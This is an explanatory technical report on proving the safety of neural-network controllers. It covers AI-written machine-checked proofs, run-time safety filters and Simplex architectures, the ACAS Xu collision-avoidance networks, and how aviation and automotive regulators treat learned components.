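By late 2026, AI had greatly reduced the work needed to write machine-checked proofs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote such proofs for security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. An earlier landmark proof, for the seL4 operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

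This should help with errors in the verifiers themselves. Yang and colleagues found such an error behind a published certificate, and the winner of VNN-COMP 2026 gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers want verifiers to supply a checkable proof whenever they report that no violation exists, but call this a longer-term goal. AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude to build Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the competition, settling 3,108 questions with no penalties for wrong answers.

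AI may also find better certificates for plants with known equations, or set shapes that grow less from step to step. That would ease the problems with curved dynamics and long horizons, but the hardness theorem would still apply. Most theorists believe that for some networks, every proof that no violation exists is extremely long. If they are right, no prover can find a short proof for those networks.

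The software libraries suited machine-checked proofs because their programs and properties had exact definitions, whereas we lack such descriptions of the world. AI can help people write a camera model or a safety specification, but a proof checker can't determine whether either is adequate. It would accept a proof that the aircraft stays on the runway for every generated image even if the generator's training photographs contained no snow.

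## Can checks at run time replace a proof about the network?

A proof about a network has to cover every state the network might encounter, whereas a check at run time only has to cover the plant's current state. Engineers can therefore leave the network uncertified, pass each of its outputs through a small component called a safety filter, and prove that the filter keeps the plant within its limits. The network's size hardly affects this proof, and one of the networks below has about a million parameters. But the proof depends on a set of safe states, a model of the plant and an estimate of its state. It also rarely guarantees that the plant reaches its target.

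### Correcting each input

Karg and Lucia describe a simple filter for linear plants. It needs a control invariant set, which is a set of states, all within the limits, from each of which some permitted input keeps the next state in the set. Let the inequalities $Cx \le c$ describe this set. When the network outputs $u_{\mathrm{NN}}(x)$, the filter applies the nearest input that satisfies both constraints:

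$$\min_{\hat u}\; \lVert \hat u - u_{\mathrm{NN}}(x) \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(Ax + B\hat u) \le c,\quad \hat u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

If the state is in the set, by definition at least one input satisfies the constraints. Any such input keeps the next state in the set, so the problem has a solution at every later step. This holds whatever the network outputs.

For the tripling plant, $x^+ = 3x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$, the largest control invariant set is $|x| \le 1/2$. At $x = 0.4$ the filter allows inputs from $-1$ to $-0.7$. It leaves a network output of $-0.8$ unchanged and replaces $-0.5$ with $-0.7$.

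With a single input, the filter only has to clip the network's output to an interval that depends on the state. With several inputs, it has to solve a quadratic program, but this has far fewer variables than the one in MPC because the filter chooses inputs for only one step. The solution is a piecewise-affine function of the state and the network's output, so engineers could store it as a table.

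If the only constraints are upper and lower limits on each input, the projection reduces to clipping and needs no invariant set. Schwan and colleagues point out that clipping is itself a small ReLU network, so an offline proof can include it. But clipping alone only keeps the input within its limits, and the state may still grow forever, as it may on the tripling plant.

Karg and Lucia used only clipping in their experiments, although both of their plants also have limits on the state. For the spring-coupled masses, the networks kept the plant within all limits from 97.7% as many starting states as the exact MPC did. For the pendulum, the figure was 95.1%. The full projection would keep the plant within its limits from every starting state in the invariant set, but Karg and Lucia warn that computing this set can be very difficult.

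### Keeping a way back open

A predictive safety filter needs only a small set of states already known to be safe, such as a neighbourhood of a resting point. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, build it from an MPC problem with an unusual objective:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\mathrm{NN}}(x) \rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x,\; x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k),\; x_k \in \mathcal{X},\; u_k \in \mathcal{U},\; x_N \in \mathcal{S}.$$

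Here $f$ is the plant's model, which may be nonlinear, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the small safe set. The filter passes the network's output unchanged if some valid plan starts with it and ends in $\mathcal{S}$. The filter can therefore operate from every state within $N$ steps of $\mathcal{S}$, without anyone having to compute that larger set. For the tripling plant with $\mathcal{S}$ given by $|x| \le 1/3$, the repaired MPC covers the same states with the same horizon.

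If a simple controller can keep the state in $\mathcal{S}$, the problem always has a solution, because the shifted plan is one. Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow sets that the state may leave without breaking any limits. The problem may then have no solution, in which case the filter shortens the horizon at each step until the state is back in $\mathcal{S}$.

When the model is uncertain, the filter tightens the limits along the plan, much as tube MPC does. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any amount of tightening, the filter keeps the plant safe with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough. The theorem gives no threshold for the error, so they used random simulations to choose the tightening for their example, a simulated pendulum. This tightening removes more than a third of the permitted range by the end of the 20-step plan.

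The learning algorithm had to swing the pendulum upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds in all, and never broke a limit. The same learned policy broke the limits without the filter.

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested such a filter on a real 1:28-scale race car. The filter computed a new plan 80 times a second and kept the car on the track even when a human driver deliberately swerved towards the wall. They also used it while training a network to race. At first the filter often stopped the network from cutting corners, but after a few rounds of retraining the filter made almost no major corrections.

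The filter's guarantees are weaker on the car than in theory. Tearle and colleagues allowed plans to leave the track at a penalty so that the optimiser always had a solution. They checked their safe set by searching for violations from 1,000 random starting points, which could miss one. The set is strictly invariant only where the track's curvature is constant, so the guarantee does not hold where a straight meets a bend.

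### Letting the network write the plan

A predictive safety filter brings back the online optimiser that explicit MPC was meant to remove. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, avoid this by training the network to output a whole plan instead of one input. At each step, their program does the following:

1. Run the network to get a plan for the current state.
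2. Simulate the plan and check that it respects every limit and ends in the terminal set.
3. If it passes, compare its cost with that of a stored fallback plan, and keep the cheaper of the two. If it fails, keep the fallback.
4. Apply the first input of the plan just kept. Shift the rest by one step, append an input from the simple terminal controller, and store the result as the next fallback.

This turns the shifted-plan proof, which does not require optimal plans, into an algorithm. If the starting plan is valid, the state therefore stays within the limits and converges to the target, however poor the network is.

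In the repaired tripling example at $x = 1/3$, the fallback input is $-1$, with a cost of 1.11. If the network outputs $-0.5$, the next state is $0.5$, outside the terminal set, so the program rejects that output. An output of $-0.8$ is valid but has a cost of 1.15, so the program rejects that too. It accepts $-0.9$, which has a cost of 1.02.

Hose and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two nonlinear plants:

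| Plant | States | Network and check | Online MPC | Safe runs without the check | Use of fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred-tank reactor | 2 | 0.083 ms | 430 ms | 99.9% | 48.8% |
| Quadcopter | 10 | 0.211 ms | 1,592 ms | 84.8% | 8.2% |

Every run with the check was safe. The program was about 5,000 and 7,500 times faster than the online solver, partly because the solver started from scratch each time.

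How often a filter intervenes is a poor measure of how dangerous the network is. On the reactor, the program used the fallback almost half the time, but nearly always because the network's plan scored slightly worse on the control objective. Only 0.2% of rejections on the reactor involved a state limit, compared with 72.5% on the quadcopter. In one run, the quadcopter crashed into a wall without the check, but avoided it with the check by following the fallback plan for three steps.

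*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* instead certifies the network itself, which requires a bound on its error at every state. With a run-time check, a large error only makes the controller fall back more often.

### Switching to a backup controller

An older approach, the Simplex architecture, replaces the network's output entirely when that output looks dangerous. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a system with a high-performance controller, a backup controller with a safety guarantee, and a decision module that switches between them. The module has to switch early, because a fast vehicle cannot stop within one time step.

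In the traditional version, the backup then stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to switch back to the network and retrains it after it proposes an unsafe action.

Engineers disagree about whether the backup itself needs a proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies the backup and the switching logic thoroughly. Another makes no assumptions about the backup, but simulates its plan at run time and always keeps the latest plan that passed.

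*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. In its simulations, several F-16s fly towards the centre of a circle, with the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks as the backup. The networks were meant for encounters between two aircraft, and with three they let two pass within 175 feet of each other. When the decision module checked and stored plans, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500.

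The method also kept 15 aircraft apart in a system with 240 state variables. Reachability analysis is already difficult with 12 state variables, but it has to cover a whole set of starting states, while this check follows one plan from one state. If the state or the model is uncertain, the check has to compute reachable sets too, which took about two milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear dynamics.

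Mehmood and colleagues note that safety alone is trivial to achieve, since a decision module could reject every new plan. The F-16s would then follow their initial safe plan forever, flying in circles. They therefore also prove that the main controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable and the backup and decision module are ideal. In a test with 12 robots, the module rejected plans ten times, and every robot still reached its destination.

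### Safe but stuck

Suppose a network controls the tripling plant with $u = -1.5x$, which is too weak, and the projection filter keeps the state within $|x| \le 1/2$. From $x = 0.1$ the state grows by half at each step until it reaches $0.3375$. The network's next output would take it to $0.506$, so the filter changes the input by $0.006$ and the state lands exactly on $0.5$. There the only permitted input is $-1$, which holds the state at $0.5$, so even a perfect controller could not bring it back. The filter keeps the state within its limits, as guaranteed, but the plant never reaches its target.

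*Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances* (2024) reports that common safety filters can cause oscillations or make a plant settle at an unintended resting point. It adds a stability guarantee to the filter, as does *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024). The cost test of Hose and colleagues serves the same purpose. But each extra condition restricts the network further, and a filter that enforces convergence does much of the controller's job.

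A filter can also hide a bad network. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) points out that a network may keep proposing unsafe inputs while the system as a whole reports no violations. It recommends counting violations both before and after the filter and testing the network with the filter switched off.

### When the model or the measurements are wrong

If the real plant multiplies its state by 3.3 instead of 3, it can recover only from states below about 0.435, yet the projection filter still permits states up to 0.5. If the network steers the plant to 0.45, the state grows to 0.485 and then to 0.60 even at full input. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the state back towards the safe region, but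 this helps only if some input can still bring the plant back.

Errors in the state estimate are just as dangerous. If the tripling plant is at 0.5 but the estimate is 0.45, the filter accepts an input of $-0.85$, and the next state is 0.65. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) report that a four-legged robot with a standard filter hit an obstacle because its position estimate had drifted.

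Filters that add a safety margin at the estimated state can still allow collisions when the estimation error is large. Other filters look for one input that is safe for every state the robot might be in, but they can be far too cautious in front of an obstacle, because the robot would need to steer left in some of those states and right in others. Rober and colleagues trained a network to set the margin, and the robot got through the obstacles, but this version has no formal guarantee.

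The network and its filter may also fail together. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a shared fault in power, memory, scheduling or state estimation can disable both. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware.

### Learned safe sets

For nonlinear plants, the standard way to compute the largest safe set is to evaluate a function on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, a plant with eight state variables needs $10^{16}$ points. Many researchers therefore train a network to represent the set.

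Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, did this for a car modelled with eight states. The network also takes track shape and tyre grip as inputs, so the same filter works on new tracks and surfaces. In tests on a full-size car near the limit of its grip, the filter kept the car within the boundaries in every session, both with a professional driver told to approach them and with an autonomous racing controller. But if the filter assumes more grip than the road offers, it can treat a state as safe when the car cannot recover from it. Sahin and colleagues also call their learned set uncertified.

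Other learned filters do well in tests. *FAITH* (2026) reports safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two simulated environments. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no violations under heavy noise, where a conventional predictive filter found no valid plan. However, these filters are themselves networks, and tests do not prove that they are safe in every state. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) states that its learned filter cannot guarantee safety in all cases, and halts the robot when the filter becomes unreliable. Halting is reasonable for a robot playing Jenga, but not for an aircraft in flight.

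Learning carries less risk when its errors affect only performance. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) keeps the original safety conditions and uses a network only to estimate how much correction each choice will require later. Across 100 collision-avoidance tests, this halved the average size of the corrections. Under the paper's assumptions, the safety guarantee holds however inaccurate the estimate is. The filter still needs a valid barrier function, and finding one is as hard as finding the invariant set.

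## What evidence do industry and regulators accept?

A stability proof can convince a control engineer that a machine is safe, but an aircraft or a car usually also needs an authority's approval. No authority is publicly known to have approved a product on the basis of its explicit MPC table, and aviation regulators don't yet accept learned components in the most critical functions. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose developers replaced a large table with neural networks, makes their caution easier to understand.

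### Where explicit MPC is in use

Most published uses of explicit MPC are experiments or designs. In power electronics, the motor controller described earlier ran on a low-cost microcontroller, but it was a research project. In aerospace, Silva and Silvestre argue that their rendezvous table would fit on a flight computer, but they do not report a flight.

The patent *Configurable automotive controller*, which dates back to a 2008 application, describes putting a general MPC template into a car engine's control unit so that engineers can adapt it without long software changes. Its drawings include the critical regions of a multiparametric quadratic program. The patent is not evidence that anyone sold such a controller.

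*Model Predictive Control of Turbocharged Gasoline Engines for Mass Production* (Bemporad, Bernardini and colleagues, 2018) reports that General Motors and the software company ODYS deployed MPC in mass-produced engine control units. The abstract doesn't specify whether the engine computer looks up a table or solves the optimisation problem online. ODYS made the software configurable for different problem formulations. That suits an online solver, which only needs new matrices, but the patent shows that engineers also considered configurable tables. This case therefore can't be counted as a deployment of explicit MPC. The same caution applies to the "smart" products for which ABB (2016) presented embedded MPC.

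Authorities judge engines mainly by measured emissions, and measuring them doesn't require knowing how the controller computes the engine's inputs. So even if a production engine used an explicit MPC table, that would not show that an authority had accepted a proof about the table.

### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers computed a table in advance by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes of an encounter. For each situation, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The advisory with the lowest score is the best (*Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, 2019).

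Like explicit MPC, this approach does the optimisation offline. But its table stores scores for sampled situations, whereas explicit MPC stores an exact formula for each region, and it has no terminal conditions to guarantee that following the scores is safe.

The table was too large for existing avionics, so the developers trained networks to approximate it. Seven quantities describe a situation. Each network takes five of them as inputs, namely the distance, two angles and the two speeds. The other two determine which network is used. These are the previous advisory, which has five options, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine. There are therefore 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 units.

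Each network has about 13,300 parameters, so all 45 fit into 2.4 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. The original table was about a thousand times larger, so it took up roughly 2.4 gigabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the table in simulation and took no longer to evaluate.

Researchers then used the networks to test verifiers, starting with Reluplex. A typical property requires the network to command a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the networks satisfy this property, but Vincent and Schwager found that others do not.

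Such a property concerns a single run of one network. The advisories could satisfy it every time yet alternate each second between "strong left" and "strong right", and the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, a verifier has to include their motion and the switching between networks.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this proof for the whole range of speeds and directions. They made the task finite by adding a step that rounds the state to a grid before a network runs. With this step, the networks behave like a large lookup table, and the verifier only has to run them, whatever their size or type. The proof then proceeds backwards:

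1. Divide all near-collisions into small cells. A near-collision means that the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states, and keep only the states in which they would have given that advisory.
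4. Repeat until no states are left, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case there is a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.

Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately. Even under these favorable conditions, their search usually found a path to a near-collision in less than a minute. When they replayed such encounters on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

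| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Near-collisions, also without rounding |
| 950–1,000 | 0–1,200 | Near-collision at 964, also without rounding |
| 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Proved safe with rounding: 3.7 million cells, 32 minutes |
| 200 | 185 | Proved safe with rounding: 38,400 cells, 61 seconds |

The third row covers speeds of about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, faster than most drones can fly. Both proofs apply only to the system with the rounding step, so the product would have to include that step.

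In one of the unsafe encounters, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from $-180$ to $180$ degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are far apart as network inputs, and Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause.

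Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions in 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, and about one in every 21 million encounters when the aircraft were also converging vertically. In 150 million simulations with vertical convergence, no aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second had a near-collision, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

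The developers originally judged the system by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened otherwise.

### What the case teaches about replacing a table

Bak and Tran examined only the networks, so their results don't show how many faults came from the compression. In one encounter, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was too late. They suggest extending the range, and a perfect copy of the table might well have failed in the same way. The fault where the angle jumps from one end of its scale to the other is more likely to come from the networks, since a table can store the same scores at both ends.

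Proving that a network is a safe replacement therefore requires showing that the table is safe in closed loop and bounding the difference between the network and the table. For explicit MPC, the terminal conditions establish that the table is safe, and a mixed-integer program can bound the difference. The ACAS Xu prototype used simulations in place of both steps.

The second step is also harder for a system that chooses between a few advisories. If the table gives "strong left" a score of 5.0 and "strong right" a score of 5.1, an error of 0.1 in each of the network's scores can reverse their order and turn the aircraft the other way. An MPC law is continuous, and a small error in the network's output is a small error in the control input. To address this problem, the networks' developers trained them to preserve the best advisory as well as the scores, but training does not guarantee this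 in every situation.

With the rounding step, the aircraft can store a small network that the verifier treats as a table. Bak and Tran think this compromise could be attractive for certification. It works only with few inputs, because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### What software standards ask for

Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C as the standard for aircraft software. The evidence it requires depends on the software's design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. For the higher levels, developers have to link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code's statements and decisions that the tests exercise. They also have to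 show that the program finishes on time even in the worst case.

A feedforward network can easily meet timing requirements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, explains why the other requirements fit badly. Nobody can link a single weight to a requirement, and a single test can achieve 100% coverage because every input runs through the whole network.

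Such coverage is weak evidence that a network is correct. Suppose a programmer implementing the hand-built network $u(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{x}{2}+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{x}{2}-1)$ gets one sign wrong and writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\tfrac{x}{2}-1)$ for the last term. A test at $x = 0$ executes all of the code and gives the correct output, 0, but at $x = 4$ the output is $-2$, twice the permitted magnitude.

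An explicit MPC table has the same weakness, since the lookup program is short and a few tests can cover it without touching most of the rows. But an engineer can check each number in a row by recomputing it from the active set and the optimisation problem, whose constraints come directly from the requirements. A network's weights can't be checked this way, because many different sets of weights produce nearly the same controller and no single weight has a correct value. So a table should fit the standard much better than a network does, although no public approval has tested this.

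DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and developers must justify every assumption. A network verifier that ignores rounding errors would not qualify without further argument. A proof also establishes only the property it states, whereas coverage analysis is meant to expose behaviour that nobody specified. The ACAS Xu networks that passed their individual tests were still part of a system that could steer an aircraft into danger.

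### The new rules for machine learning

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agree that the old standards are not enough for machine learning. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". EASA is writing general rules first, while the FAA works from individual applications.

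EASA published its first rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for AI systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the standards to different areas of aviation.

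The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

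| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Published 2011 | Aircraft software in general | Can replace some reviews and tests |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Models trained offline by supervised learning, up to level C | Secondary: the approach is based on measured performance |
| EASA's guidance and NPA 2025-07 | Final guidance for assistance and teaming; rules proposed | Assistance and human–AI cooperation first | Under study as an accepted method |
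| FAA policy | Case by case | Fixed models, less critical functions first | No general rule |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | AI in road vehicles | One possible kind of evidence |
| ASTM F3269 | Published 2017, revised 2021 | Aircraft functions behind a run-time monitor | Most useful for the monitor and backup |

The limits in the second row affect the choice of training method. The planned standard covers a network that imitates an MPC controller, because the network learns from examples before deployment. It does not cover networks trained by reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE does not expect a first analysis of what those would need until June 2027. But EASA's draft guidance of June 2026, which was open for comment until August, covers both reinforcement learning and systems that run without a person present (EASA, 2026).

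Neither kind of network could yet control an aircraft if the network's failure might be catastrophic. ED-324 stops at level C, and EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B at first. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's limit to a lack of operating experience and accepted assurance methods.

The FAA has issued no comparable general rules. On 28 September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft policy of any kind. But the agency has approved a way to certify one network. Collins wanted to replace a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes with a compact network, much as engineers replace an online MPC. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how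 such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, list no formal proof among the evidence.

### Where a proof would count

The FAA worries that ED-324 focuses on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for the finished model's properties, such as its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, and its sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly). Most of these properties are statistical, but sensitivity is close to the Lipschitz constant that Fabiani and Goulart compute exactly, and a worst-case error bound is stronger evidence than an average error.

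EASA similarly asks for measurable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study with Collins, concluded that formal methods can help show that a model is stable and robust and behaves as intended. But it recommends no particular tool, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which methods meet EASA's objectives. So a developer with a valid Lyapunov function would have to persuade the authority that it meets them.

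Run-time assurance may be an easier route. ASTM F3269 describes how to pair a complex function with a monitor that can hand control to a trusted backup, as in the Simplex architecture. Developers can then concentrate their proofs and tests on the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler than the network. But neither regulator relaxes its requirements for a network because it is part of a larger system, so the applicant has to show that the monitor catches the network's failures. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, assessed run-time assurance among other methods and still called for significant advances before such systems can enter critical use.

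Car makers have more freedom to choose their evidence. ISO 26262, the general safety standard for vehicle electronics, recommends formal verification of software at its two highest safety levels but doesn't require it. ISO/PAS 8800, which adds guidance for AI, calls for an argument that the AI component is safe enough, supported by evidence about its data, training, testing and use. A proof about a network could support part of that argument, but the maker would still have to show that the plant model and the assumed range of conditions match real driving.

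A practical advantage of certificates in any of these systems is that someone else can check them. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, a developer could use any program, including an AI model, to search for a Lyapunov function, as long as a separate, trusted program checks the result. This checker can be short for a quadratic function on a small table, but most neural certificates require a large verifier, and someone would have to show that the verifier itself can be trusted.
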